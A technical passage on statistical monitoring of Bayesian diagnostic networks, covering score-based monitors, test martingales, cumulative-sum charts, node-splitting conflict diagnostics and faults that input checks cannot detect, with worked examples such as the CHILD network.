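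The global monitor for a case is −log P(e), where e is all the evidence in that case. It can be computed for any set of findings. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that its expectation and variance are generally laborious to compute when some variables are hidden, so they use it mainly to compare models. With a fixed network and a fixed set of tests, a program can estimate the expectation and variance just once, by simulation.

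These monitors can give very different results. Suppose a fault in the four-finding network's inputs makes the first finding read as absent in every patient. After 100 patients, 10 of whom have D, the average values of Z are as follows.

| Monitor | What it needs | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The findings | +0.2 |
| Node, unconditional | The first finding | −4.0 |
| Node, conditional | All four findings | +0.4 |
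| Parent-child, patients with D | The first finding and the diagnosis | +9.5 |
| Parent-child, patients without D | The first finding and the diagnosis | −2.2 |

The global monitor barely moves because two effects cancel. In most patients, the network gives the finding's absence a high probability, so the score is slightly better than usual. In the few patients who have the other three findings, the network gives its absence a low probability, so the score is much worse. The conditional monitor mixes the same two groups. The parent-child monitors separate them, but only after someone has established which patients have D.

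*Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* uses node and parent-child monitors together on a network built from a New Zealand study of child health. Both node monitors for one of the network's four variables exceeded 1.96, and a parent-child monitor then linked the poor fit to one combination of values of that variable's parent nodes.

### CHILD on 168 babies

Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested the monitors on CHILD, the network for diagnosing "blue" babies, using the records of 168 babies referred to Great Ormond Street in 1988 and 1989. The records covered ten of the network's 20 variables, including the final diagnosis. They ran the network with its tables fixed at the expert's estimates, and again with tables that adapted after each baby. For the adaptive run, they treated each of the expert's estimates as a small imaginary sample and added the real cases to it.

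These are the values of Z for seven of the ten variables.

| Variable | Babies | Unconditional, frozen | Unconditional, learning | Conditional, frozen | Conditional, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 168 | 5.93 | 2.61 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Birth asphyxia | 120 | 5.78 | 1.96 | 1.55 | 0.38 |
| Age at presentation | 165 | −3.39 | −0.59 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Heart chamber report | 141 | −4.11 | 0.06 | −3.01 | −1.17 |
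| Lower-body oxygen | 45 | −1.39 | −0.98 | −2.26 | −2.13 |
| Carbon dioxide report | 146 | −5.57 | −1.55 | −5.10 | −1.25 |
| Grunting report | 165 | −3.79 | −0.62 | −3.99 | −0.52 |

The frozen network's forecasts of disease were clearly wrong, with a Z of 5.93. Learning reduced this to 2.61, which is still beyond 1.96 because the total includes the early babies, scored before the network had adapted. Monitoring a learning network therefore tests whether it is adapting quickly enough. For a fixed network, the frozen columns are the relevant ones. Their conditional Z for disease is only 1.39, so the network predicted the diagnosis acceptably once it had the other findings, and its main fault was in its estimates of how common the diseases were.

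The global monitors show how quickly a network with frozen tables can start to predict worse than one that learns. After about 25 babies, the learning version of CHILD was assigning the evidence a higher probability than the frozen version. After about 52, a learning version of the much cruder "idiot's Bayes" network was also doing better than the frozen CHILD. The frozen CHILD gave the highest probability to the correct disease in 99 of the 168 babies, compared with 110 for the learning version. The crude learning network got 113 right, although its global score was worse than that of the learning CHILD. The rankings can differ because a global monitor scores how well a model predicts all the evidence, most of which isn't the diagnosis.

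The true probabilities for real babies are unknown, so we cannot check whether a monitor has found the right fault. Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter (1993), in *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems*, therefore tested monitors on simulated data. They report that the monitors detected departures from both the network's graph and its probabilities. This supports using the monitors for the kinds of faults that were simulated, but a simulation can include only faults that somebody has thought of.

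### The babies with birth asphyxia

Of the 168 babies, 31 had suffered birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. Their diagnoses differed greatly from what the expert had predicted in the row of the disease table that applies to them.

| Disease | Expert's estimate | Expected babies | Observed babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent foetal circulation (PFC) | 20% | 6.20 | 19 |
| Transposition of the great arteries | 30% | 9.30 | 3 |
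| Tetralogy of Fallot | 25% | 7.75 | 1 |
| PAIVS | 15% | 4.65 | 2 |
| Obstructed pulmonary veins (TAPVD) | 5% | 1.55 | 0 |
| Lung disease | 5% | 1.55 | 6 |

Spiegelhalter and colleagues checked this row in two ways, one of which was a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same data. They compared the expert's opinion with a "reference" opinion that favoured no disease and carried the weight of a single case. Both opinions were updated as cases came in. The expert's total score was 42.8 and the reference's was 43.8, a Bayes factor of 2.7 in the expert's favour.

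The other was a significance test based on Box's proposal. The test multiplies the usual chi-squared statistic for the counts, 54.14, by 0.149 to allow for the expert's uncertainty. The result is 8.07, with a printed p-value of 0.17 (8.07 gives 0.15, but the conclusion is the same). The team read this as slight evidence against the expert, and called the disagreement an example of Lindley's paradox, in which a significance test counts against a hypothesis that a Bayes factor favours. This can happen because a Bayes factor also depends on how well the alternative predicts the data. The expert's opinion predicted the babies' diseases poorly, but the reference opinion, which spread its probability over all six diseases, did slightly worse.

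The disagreement is mild, but neither result applies to a fixed network. The expert's opinion carried the weight of only 4.25 imaginary babies, so new cases could easily revise it but could hardly contradict it. A fixed network does not revise its probabilities. If PFC really occurred in 20% of these babies, the probability of 19 or more cases among 31 would be about six in ten million. The frozen row's total score is 57.3, so the learning reference gave the diagnoses a probability about 700,000 times higher than the frozen row did.

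But Z is only 2.5 for the frozen row. Each baby with PFC scores 1.609, and the expected score is 1.614, so the excess of PFC has almost no effect on the total. Nearly all the signal comes from the six babies with lung disease. The logarithmic score can thus miss even a tripling in an outcome's frequency if the outcome's score is close to the expected score. Comparing the counts directly doesn't have this weakness.

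Early values of Z also depend heavily on single cases. With learning, it was 0.035 after the first of these babies and 2.25 after the second, whose disease had been given a probability of about 4%. (The paper names the disease as TAPVD, which doesn't appear in the final counts. Lung disease had the same prior probability.)

### When the inputs are too predictable

In the complete set of frozen results for CHILD, 11 of the 20 node monitors were above 2 or below −2, and nine of those were negative. A negative Z means that the observed values were, on the whole, more probable than expected. Spiegelhalter and colleagues took this to mean that the expert's probabilities were too cautious, with likely values occurring even more often than predicted. This caution weakened the effect of the evidence, which was often not enough to move a rarer disease into first place.

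A faulty input can have the same effect. Suppose the connection to the laboratory fails and the four-finding network receives "all absent" for every patient. This is the network's most probable pattern, with a surprise index of 1.0, so no check for improbable evidence in a single case will raise an alarm. Each patient scores 0.31, which is 0.84 below the expectation. After N patients

Z = −0.84 N / (1.469 √N) = −0.57 √N

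which passes −1.96 at the twelfth patient. A two-sided 5% test planned for 12 patients would therefore detect the fault. A test that looked only for high scores would never do so, however many patients arrived, because no pattern scores lower than this one.

The probability that 12 real patients in a row have no findings is 0.733¹², or 2.4%. The normal approximation gives a 2.5% probability of a false alarm on the low side, so it is accurate here despite the small number of patients. Even without calculating a logarithm, a user who saw 12 blank records in a row would probably ask why. With more findings, even a single blank record can be suspicious, since the most probable pattern may be very rare.

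Z responds more slowly to a fault that occurs later, because the earlier patients contribute so much to the variance. If the connection fails after 1,000 ordinary patients, with Z at zero, it takes 114 blank records for Z to reach −1.96.

### Checking after every case

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test after a number of patients fixed in advance. A user who checks Z after every patient and acts the first time it passes ±1.96 risks a false alarm at each check. If the four-finding network fits its inputs, the probability of at least one false alarm is 4.7% after the first patient, 8.1% after the second and 10.7% after the third.

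Even when the forecasts are correct, the probability that Z has crossed any fixed threshold approaches 100% as monitoring continues. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running sum strays from its expectation, and which Dawid and Vovk propose as a separate criterion for good forecasts. The largest values of Z grow in proportion to √(2 log log V), where V is the total variance so far. This growth is extremely slow but has no limit.

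One remedy is to decide in advance when to test. Dawid and Vovk describe a rule that waits until the total variance reaches a chosen level and then tests the network once. This works even if patients have different medical tests, because patients whose results are hard to predict add more to the total. But the user has to ignore whatever happens before the network is tested, and has no protection afterwards.

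### Test martingales

A straw model, the crude alternative used to score single cases, also provides a monitor that a user can check at any time. Multiply the ratios from successive cases:

M = [P_straw(e₁) / P_net(e₁)] × … × [P_straw(e_N) / P_net(e_N)]

M starts at 1 and can't become negative. If the network is right, M's expected value after the next case equals its current value. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale.

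M extends the sceptic's bet on a single case to a sequence. It is the capital of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes all of it on each patient in turn. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching £20. Because the bets are fair, the gambler's average capital can't exceed £1, whatever the plan. If the probability of ever reaching £20 is p, the average is at least 20p, so p can't exceed 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the monitor's entire life. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses this result, which Jean Ville published in 1939, to bound a continuous monitor's false-alarm rate.

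Dawid and Vovk call the gambler's capital a "farthingale" and propose the inverse of its highest value as a measure of mismatch. They also show that, when every forecast density is positive, any positive farthingale can be written as a product of such ratios, so the user is always betting on some alternative, as with a single case.

The choice of straw model determines what M can detect. The uniform model cannot detect the failed laboratory connection, because each blank record multiplies M by 0.085. A straw model that predicts only blank records multiplies M by 1.364 each time, so M reaches 20 at the tenth record. However, with this model M falls to zero at the first patient with a finding and stays there.

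A safer bet splits the initial £1 equally between the blank-record model and a model in which the prevalence of D is 30%. The combined capital is still a test martingale. If the connection fails at the start, the capital passes 20 at the twelfth record, which is also when the two-sided Z test planned for 12 patients would raise its alarm. But the user could have checked M after every patient without exceeding the 5% limit.

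The straw model may also learn from earlier cases, as long as it fixes its forecast for each case before seeing it. The reference opinion for the babies with birth asphyxia does this. Using its forecasts to bet against the frozen row would have turned £1 into about £700,000 over the 31 diagnoses. If the row were correct, the probability of the £1 ever growing to that amount would be less than one in 700,000.

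The true false-alarm rate is often below the 5% limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) traces the gap to three sources: capital that jumps past the threshold, games that are less than fair, and capital left in sequences that never reach the threshold. In the simple blank-record bet, the whole gap comes from the jump. The capital goes from 16.4 to 22.3 at the tenth record, so the true rate is 1/22.3, or 4.5%. The paper also shows how to lower the threshold without losing the guarantee when such quantities can be calculated.

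### Cumulative-sum charts

A test martingale reacts quickly to a fault that is present from the beginning but slowly to one that appears later, because the gambler tends to lose capital while the network fits. In the four-finding network, betting on a prevalence of 30% shrinks the capital by a factor of about 70,000 over 100 ordinary patients. If the prevalence then rises, the gambler must win back that loss before the martingale can signal the change.

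The cumulative-sum chart, which dates from the 1950s, solves this by forgiving losses. It multiplies by the same ratios, but whenever the running product C has fallen below 1, it starts again from 1 before the next case:

C_N = max(C_{N−1}, 1) × P_straw(e_N) / P_net(e_N)

The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold A. People usually plot the logarithm of C, which turns the product into a sum. For the blank-record model, the chart just counts consecutive blank records. With A = 1,000, the alarm comes after 23 in a row, whether or not ordinary patients came before them.

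Because the gambler's losses are repeatedly forgiven, the game is no longer fair. The 5% lifetime limit no longer holds, and the chart will eventually raise a false alarm. However, the average number of cases before the first false alarm, called the average run length, is at least A. This follows from a version of the game in which the gambler receives a fresh £1 at every patient and each pound grows separately. The average total capital equals the number of pounds handed out, and the chart's value never exceeds the total capital. The gambler must therefore receive at least A pounds on average, one per patient, before the chart can reach A. Statisticians call a process with this property an e-detector, and according to *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), any method of building test martingales yields one with almost no extra work.

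The actual average can be much longer. For the blank-record chart, it is about 4,700 patients, against a guarantee of 1,000.

A monitor can also keep the lifetime limit and still react to late changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes PITMonitor, which checks whether a model's forecasts remain calibrated. PITMonitor divides its initial capital among an endless series of bets, each starting at a different case. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's limit still applies, but later bets start with very little capital. The same method works with ratios from a straw model.

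The table compares the three monitors when the prevalence of D rises from 10% to 30% and the straw model sets the prevalence at 30%. The second monitor gives a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) to the bet that starts at patient t. The delays are approximate because the calculation assumes that each monitor changes at its average rate.

| Ordinary patients before the rise | Delay of a single test martingale, alarm at 20 | Delay with staggered bets, alarm at 20 | Delay of a cumulative-sum chart, alarm at 1,000 |
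|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 patients | 25 patients | 47 patients |
| 100 | 96 patients | 83 patients | 47 patients |
| 1,000 | 781 patients | 114 patients | 47 patients |
| False alarms | At most 5% ever | At most 5% ever | At least 1,000 patients on average before the first |

The single test martingale is best only at the very start. After 1,000 patients, the staggered bets take more than twice as long as the chart to detect a problem, because of their lifetime limit on false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) likewise notes that controlling the probability of a false alarm often lengthens the delay. If an alarm only leads someone to look through the recent records, the chart is the better choice because it is faster and an occasional false alarm does little harm. If an alarm takes the network out of service, the staggered bets are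 more suitable.

An average run length can also be misleading. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that false alarms can be concentrated at the start even when the average is high. For example, a monitor that raised a false alarm at the first patient half the time, and at the 2,000th otherwise, would have an average run length of just over 1,000. The paper adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any given time.

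All these guarantees assume that the monitor's probabilities are right when nothing has changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows what can happen when they are wrong, in models that keep adapting to their inputs while monitoring themselves. It replayed 405 runs on clean data through a cumulative-sum chart and a related detector, and both raised alarms in every run, even with a threshold of 100,000. It also cautions that the run-length guarantee covers only the first false alarm and doesn't limit how many follow if the detector restarts.

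A fixed network's monitor can fail in a similar way if the cases aren't independent. Suppose the hospital's software enters every patient twice. Five patients without findings then produce ten blank records, and the false-alarm rate of the simple blank-record bet rises from 4.5% to 21%, even though the network describes every patient correctly.

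## Finding the part of the network that fails

An alarm from the total score suggests that something is wrong with a network or its inputs, but not which table to repair. Checking each variable separately can also mislead, because an error in one variable's table distorts the predictions for all its descendants. Suppose the prevalence of D in the four-finding network rises from 10% to 30%. Each finding then occurs in 30.5% of patients, while the network predicts 13.5%. In a batch of 100 patients, the unconditional node monitors for all four findings will be about five standard deviations off, even though the tables for the findings are correct.

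A user can narrow down the failure by estimating the prevalence from each finding separately. If a finding occurs in a share f of patients and its table is right, the prevalence is (f − 0.05)/0.85. In this batch, all four findings give about 30%, which doesn't match D's table. If only the first finding had become more frequent, it would give 30% while the others gave 10%, and the user would suspect the first finding's table or the test itself. Node splitting turns this kind of comparison into a formal test.

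### Splitting a node

Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, developed the method for grouped data, such as patients within hospitals. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, extended it to any node of a directed acyclic graph. It has four steps:

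1. Choose a node θ, and sort the evidence about it into two groups that are connected only through θ.
2. Replace θ with two copies, θ_a and θ_b, and attach one group of evidence to each.
3. Infer each copy from its own group alone. If a copy is left without a prior, give it a reference prior, which adds as little information as possible.
4. Draw many pairs of values, one from each posterior, and record the difference δ = θ_a − θ_b.

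If the two groups agree, zero will be an ordinary value for δ. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's conflict p-value measures how far out in the tail it lies:

c = 2 × min[ Pr(δ ≤ 0), Pr(δ > 0) ]

A small value indicates conflict. (Presanis and colleagues admit that the name is possibly a misnomer, since c really measures consistency.)

In the earlier example, the network's prevalence of 10% was estimated from 50 training records, and 18 of 100 new patients had D. The training records give a distribution for the prevalence θ_a, centred on 10%, and the new patients give one for θ_b, centred on 18%. A draw of θ_a exceeds a draw of θ_b about 7.6% of the time, so c is 0.15. If the table is frozen at exactly 10%, θ_a is a single number. Only 0.7% of the draws of θ_b fall below it, so c is 0.015.

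The one-sided values, 0.076 and 0.007, are close to the 0.086 and 0.010 that predictive checks gave for the same patients. The predictive checks gave slightly larger values because they include the full probability of the observed result, 18. Marshall and Spiegelhalter prove that in a simple normal model the conflict p-value equals the p-value from predicting one group's data using all the others. The conflict p-value has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of discrepancy.

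### Overlap, and data used twice

O'Hagan proposed a different comparison in 2003. The two distributions of θ are scaled so that each peaks at 1, and z is the height at which the curves cross between the peaks. The measure of conflict is −2 ln z. O'Hagan takes a value below 1 to mean no conflict and 4 or more to mean clear conflict.

For two normal curves, the measure is the square of the distance between the means divided by the sum of the standard deviations. The thresholds therefore don't give a constant false-alarm rate. A value of 4 corresponds to a conflict p-value of 0.005 if the curves are equally wide, but 0.046 if one of them is so narrow that it is practically a fixed value.

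The curves usually depend on other unknown quantities, so O'Hagan takes the median of the measure over the posterior distribution of those quantities. That posterior comes from all the data, including the data under test. Dahl, Gåsemyr and Natvig objected to this double use in 2007. Their version, as Presanis and colleagues describe it, splits the data between the two sides, scales each curve to have an area of 1 instead of a height of 1, and measures conflict from the curves' means and variances. Gåsemyr and Natvig later replaced the means and variances with tail areas, which brought their measure very close to the conflict p-value.

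*Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) compares several methods on a data set from O'Hagan's paper. The data set has five groups of six measurements. Four groups have means between 1.34 and 1.67, and the fifth has a mean of 4.44. The model assumes the true group means follow a normal distribution. The table includes the method Bayarri and Castellanos prefer, the partial posterior predictive check, which removes the information in the chosen statistic before estimating the unknown quantities.

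| Check | Result with O'Hagan's priors | Result with noninformative priors | Uses the data twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hagan's measure, fifth group | 4.81 | 1.36 | Yes |
| Conflict p-value, fifth group | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Posterior predictive p-value, largest group mean | – | 0.40 | Yes |
| Partial posterior predictive p-value, largest group mean | – | 0.01 | No |

O'Hagan's measure detects the odd group only with his own priors, and the posterior predictive check misses it. Bayarri and Castellanos ran simulations only for the predictive checks. With ten groups whose true means followed a strongly skewed distribution, the partial check rejected the normal model at the 5% level in 42% of trials, and the posterior predictive check never rejected it. They tested O'Hagan's measure and the conflict p-value on only two data sets, each with one conspicuous outlier.

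The second data set records heart operations on infants in 12 English hospitals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary 41 of 143 patients died, or 29%, compared with 11% at the other hospitals combined. O'Hagan's measure for Bristol was 3.11, between his two thresholds. Marshall and Spiegelhalter analysed the same hospitals with a slightly different model and got a one-sided conflict p-value of 0.0019 when they compared Bristol with the other 11. When they left Bristol's data in the comparison, the p-value rose to 0.024. Including Bristol roughly doubles the estimated spread between hospitals, from 0.19 to 0.40 on the log-odds scale, which makes Bristol's death rate look less unusual. The posterior predictive p-value was higher still, at 0.23, because that check also simulates new deaths from Bristol's estimated rate.

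Marshall and Spiegelhalter call a hospital divergent if it doesn't belong to the distribution that describes the others, and extreme if it belongs but lies in the tail. This distinction resembles the one between out-of-domain and rare cases, and it also depends on the model. When they assumed in advance that hospitals differ little, Bristol's p-value fell to 0.00001.

### Twelve studies of HIV

Presanis and colleagues apply node splitting to a model that combines 12 studies of HIV among women attending prenatal clinics. The model divides the women into those born in sub-Saharan Africa, those who inject drugs, and the rest. Its unknown quantities include the size and HIV prevalence of each group, and the share of infected women already diagnosed. Some studies measure one of these quantities directly, while others measure a combination.

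The researchers first split the graph at each of the six quantities with a direct measurement, and then at the quantity measured by each of the 12 studies. Both sets of splits showed that the same two studies conflicted with the rest. One found that 12 of 882 women injected drugs, and the other found HIV in 10 of 473 women who injected drugs.

The raw figures suggest why. Multiplying the two proportions implies that 0.029% of all the women both inject drugs and have HIV. A third study found HIV in 74 of 136,139 women born outside sub-Saharan Africa, so drug users should account for about 59% of the infections in that group. The model assumes that all infected drug users and about 12% of other infected women carry a type of the virus called serotype B. On those figures, about 20 of the 31 infected women in another study should have had serotype B, but only five did. In a further study, 17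 diagnosed women were born outside sub-Saharan Africa. The same figures imply that at least nine of them injected drugs, but only four did.

These results contradict the product of the first two proportions, and lowering either proportion would remove most of the conflict. This would explain why both studies stand out, so the splits can't be used to tell which of them is wrong. The assumption about serotype B could also be wrong, but the study of diagnosed women supports the same conclusion without relying on it.

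A high p-value can simply mean that one side has little information. In a second example, Presanis and colleagues split a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic at the number of people with symptoms. One side used blood surveys, and the other used estimates from doctors' consultations together with records of severe cases. The p-values were below 0.1 for children. For adults, the surveys were so small that they fit a very wide range of numbers, and no conflict appeared. In the unsplit model, the conflict lowered the estimated share of infections that cause symptoms to an implausible level, so it did not show up as a poor fit to the data.

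### Many splits of one graph

A user who doesn't know where the fault is will want to split the graph in many places, which raises the false-alarm rate. The tests also depend on each other, because they share most of their evidence. If the 12 hospitals' p-values were independent, the squares of the corresponding standardised scores would add up to about 12. In Marshall and Spiegelhalter's closely matching predictive checks, the total is 12.9, but Bristol contributes 8.3. The other 11 hospitals contribute less than 5, because Bristol is in the comparison group for each of them and makes them look ordinary.

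The Bonferroni correction remains valid for dependent tests, and Bristol's p-value remains significant after it (12 × 0.0019 is 0.023). A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Marshall and Spiegelhalter set this limit at 5% when they checked how quickly antibodies declined in 106 vaccinated children. They flagged four children, and removing those children hardly changed the study's conclusions.

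Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2017), in *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, account for the dependence directly. They treat the differences from all the splits as jointly normal, estimate their correlations, and compare each standardised difference with the largest one that chance would produce. They also test all the differences together. In a model of HIV among men in Poland who have sex with men, this overall test gave strong evidence of a conflict somewhere in the graph (p = 0.001). Two of the six separate splits had p-values of 0.008 and 0.039 before adjustment, but none of the six was below 0.05 afterwards.

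Even the overall test depends on how the user splits the evidence. The same paper combines 24 trials of four approaches to giving up smoking and splits the evidence in five ways. One split gave an overall p-value of 0.95, and two others gave 0.23 and 0.27. The test can detect a conflict between two trials only if the split separates them. The researchers therefore recommend splitting every possible node first, and then leaving out one or two sources of evidence at a time. Each split needs another run of inference, and *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) aims to reduce the computation this requires.

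### From tables to single patients

Most of this work concerns continuous quantities estimated from a data set, and the R-INLA paper suggests that "parameter-splitting" would be a better name. The entries in a discrete network's tables are such quantities, so a user can compare each one with a batch of new cases, as with the prevalence of D. The main difference is that a fixed entry has no uncertainty of its own.

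For a single patient, the node to split is a hidden variable with a few possible values, and the difference between two diseases has no meaning. For this situation Presanis and colleagues (2013) use the probability that the two copies take the same value:

c = Σ P(θ_a = k | y_a) × P(θ_b = k | y_b)

where the sum runs over the values k, and y_a and y_b are the two groups of evidence. In their example, one copy has only the disease's prior probability π and the other has only a positive result from a test that is right 90% of the time. Then c = 0.1 + 0.8π, which is never below 0.1.

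This split between prior and findings does not work well as a check on the four-finding network. A typical patient with D, who has all four findings, gets a c of 0.10, while the odd patient with two findings gets 0.27. A low value here mostly means the findings point to something rare.

Splitting the findings from each other works better. Both copies of D get a prior of one half. One copy gets the two findings that are present, and the other gets the two that are absent. The probability of D is then 99.7% in the first copy and 1.1% in the second, so c is 0.014. For the patient with all four findings, c is 0.99 however the findings are split into pairs. But if each copy gets one present and one absent finding from the patient with two of each, c is 0.55 and the conflict disappears.

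This c is not a p-value, because it depends on how many values D has. Two copies with no evidence agree half the time if D has two values, and a sixth of the time if it has six, like the disease node in CHILD. Dividing each term of the sum by the prior probability of k corrects for this. If both copies also start from the network's prior, the corrected sum equals P(y_a, y_b) / [P(y_a) × P(y_b)]. This ratio is 0.042 for the odd patient's present and absent findings. Its negative base-2 logarithm is 4.57, the same conflict that Jensen and colleagues' decomposition gave between these two groups. If the user chose the groups in advance, Laskey's bound also applies, so at most 4.2% of covered patients would show a conflict this strong.

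The hidden variable must also be the only connection between the two groups. In a larger network, the user may have to split several variables together. The user can find suitable sets in a junction tree, because the variables shared by two neighbouring clusters separate the evidence on either side.

### What kind of fault

A split can show where evidence conflicts without showing what kind of change would fix the model. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, address this by adding a parameter that represents a specific departure from the model. They calculate how steeply the log probability of the data rises or falls as the parameter moves away from its assumed value. They report that the method detected inconsistent data sources in simulations, and apply it to a model of influenza severity.

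The same calculation helps with the earlier batch of 100 patients, six of whom had two findings. If the parameter is the prevalence of D, the slope is proportional to the gap between the sum of the patients' posterior probabilities (9.7) and its expected value (10), which is only 0.1 standard deviations. If the parameter is the share of patients who come from the uniform straw model, each patient contributes the straw-model ratio minus one, and the total is 80, or 2.6 standard deviations above its expected value of zero. Allowing for a source of patients that the network doesn't list would therefore improve the fit much more than changing the prevalence.

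*Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2021) describes an R package for checking the validity of a finished discrete network. The network has to be in the format of another R package, bnlearn, which can convert files from most other programs. bnmonitor includes sensitivity analysis, which measures how much an answer changes when an entry in one of the network's tables is altered. This shows which faults would matter, but it can't detect whether a fault is present. For example, raising the prevalence of D to 30% more than doubles the probability for a patient with two findings, but changes it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point for a patient with all four.

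## Changes that checks on inputs miss

A patient has all four findings of the four-finding network, but the cause is a disease that the network doesn't list. The network gives D, the disease it does list, a probability of 99.99%. It assigns the findings a probability of 0.066. Their surprise index is 0.27 and their conflict is −7.63, so neither measure raises an alarm. Neither straw model predicts the findings better than the network does, and splitting them into two pairs gives almost the same probability of D from each pair.

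Suppose the unlisted disease affects 1% of the people without D and always produces all four findings. By Laskey's odds formula, a patient with all four findings has a 12% chance of having it, so the correct probability of D is 88%. Even someone who knew about the unlisted disease could not tell from the findings which of the two diseases this patient has.

A batch of patients contains only a little information about the change. The share of patients with all four findings rises from 6.6% to 7.5%. About 2,900 patients are needed for the number with all four findings to be, on average, 1.96 standard deviations too high, and about 30,000 for the total logarithmic score to be as far off. A user who noticed the excess would probably mistake it for a slight rise in the prevalence of D.

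### When the findings change their meaning

A network's joint probability is P(d | e) × P(e), and a check on inputs tests only P(e). If P(d | e) changes while P(e) stays the same, the check cannot detect the change.

Suppose a clinic runs only the first two of the four tests, and the prevalence of D rises from 10% to 20%. At the same time, a new version of the tests is less sensitive but more specific, so each finding is present in 64.5% of patients with D, down from 90%, and in 0.75% of the others, down from 5%.

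| Findings present | Share of patients, before and after | Probability of D before | Probability of D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.3% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Exactly one | 10.4% | 17.4% | 88.5% |
| Both | 8.3% | 97.3% | 99.9% |

The two changes cancel exactly in the second column. The fixed network still gives a patient with one finding a 17.4% chance of D, when the correct figure is 88.5%. Checking the inputs of more patients would not reveal the error.

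More tests would expose this change, but not every change. If half the patients who would have had D instead have a new disease that produces each of the four findings just as often as D does, all sixteen patterns keep their old probabilities. A patient with all four findings then has a 50% chance of D, but the network still gives 99.99%. To discover this error, somebody has to diagnose at least some patients by other means.

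Steinhardt and Liang (2016) give a simpler example in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. A program learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and then people swap the names of the two digits. The images stay the same, but every answer is now wrong. Steinhardt and Liang point out that without some assumption about how the target relates to the inputs, that relation could be anything.

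### Hidden variables that explain too much

A misfit can also go undetected because one of the network's hidden variables accounts for almost any findings. Builders often add such variables for good reasons, such as to allow for errors in the records.

Suppose the four-finding network had a hidden variable for the quality of the record. With probability 10% the record is scrambled, and each finding is then equally likely to be present or absent. The network now predicts that 5.3% of patients will have exactly two findings, up from 1.7%. Six of the 100 patients in the earlier batch had two findings, and the new variable raises the p-value for that count from 0.0075 to 0.44. If the largest group of patients with the same two findings has four members, the p-value for that group rises from 0.0012 to about 0.07.

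The hidden variable also looks normal. Seth and colleagues' check compares draws of a hidden variable with its prior. For this batch, the probabilities that each record is scrambled add up to 8.3, close to the 10 expected under the prior. If an unlisted disease caused the six odd cases, the network would still give each one a 71% probability of being scrambled, and a doctor would repeat tests that were correct the first time.

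Such a variable has the same effect as an "other" state that nobody looks at. Users can address this with checks that the flexible part of the model can't satisfy by itself. Seth and colleagues endorse Belin and Rubin's advice to look for discrepancies that the model would not fit automatically. Here a user could repeat the tests on a few patients whose records the network classifies as scrambled. The repeat tests should be free of the random errors but still show the findings of an unlisted disease.

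### Findings that nobody recorded

A dependence between two findings can be checked only in patients who have both tests. Suppose a new supplier's version of the second test responds to the same substance as the first, so that the two tests always agree when given to the same patient. Each is still positive in 90% of patients with D and 5% of the others. If no patient has both tests, the findings that reach the network have the same distribution as before.

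The error matters when a doctor orders both tests. For a patient with the first two findings present and the other two absent, the network gives a 28.5% chance of D. The correct probability is 2.2%, because the second result only repeats the first.

Findings may also be missing for a reason that carries information. That information is lost when a network sums over the possible results of a blank. Suppose the clinic's staff enter only the findings that are present. The patient with two findings present and two absent, who had the lowest surprise index in the network, now has the two absent findings left blank. The probability of D rises from 28.5% to 97.3%, and the case no longer looks unusual, with a surprise index of 0.19 and a conflict of −2.19 for the two entered findings.

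A monitor on a single finding would detect this habit quickly, because the finding is present in every patient for whom anyone enters it, and the network gives three in a row a probability of only 0.25%. Other habits don't affect the scores. Suppose doctors order tests only for people who look ill, and the builders estimated the 10% prevalence of D from patients who had the tests. If 1% of untested patients have D, the network still gives each of them a 10% probability of having it. An untested patient has no findings, so P(e) is 1 and every score is zero.

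### Faults that get lost in a large network

When a network consists of many loosely connected parts, its total score combines the ordinary variation of all of them. A fault in one part is noticeable in the total only if its effect is large compared with that combined variation.

Suppose a hospital combines a hundred networks like the four-finding one, for a hundred unrelated diseases with four findings each. The prevalence of one disease rises from 10% to 30%. In the single network, the average standardised total reaches 1.96 after about 30 patients. In the combined network, the excess per patient is the same but the standard deviation is ten times larger, so it takes about 3,000 patients.

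Testing each part separately detects the change much sooner. With a Bonferroni correction for a hundred tests, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.48, and the test on the part at fault reaches it after about 95 patients. That is three times as many patients as a small network would need, whereas testing the total takes a hundred times as many.

The problem is partly real for single patients. Each part's least probable kind of result, exactly two findings, occurs in 1.7% of patients. In a network of a hundred parts, the average patient has one or two parts in that state even when nothing is wrong.

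Seth and colleagues describe the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between real and simulated data over a whole class of possible statistics. Using it might avoid the choice between total and parts, but they report that it does not work well with many variables unless the user first reduces their number.

### High probability is not familiarity

The patient with the unlisted disease passed because the findings were probable. Even inputs from a completely different source can get a high probability. Machine-learning researchers found this in 2018 with deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data. They had expected these models to give such inputs a low probability.

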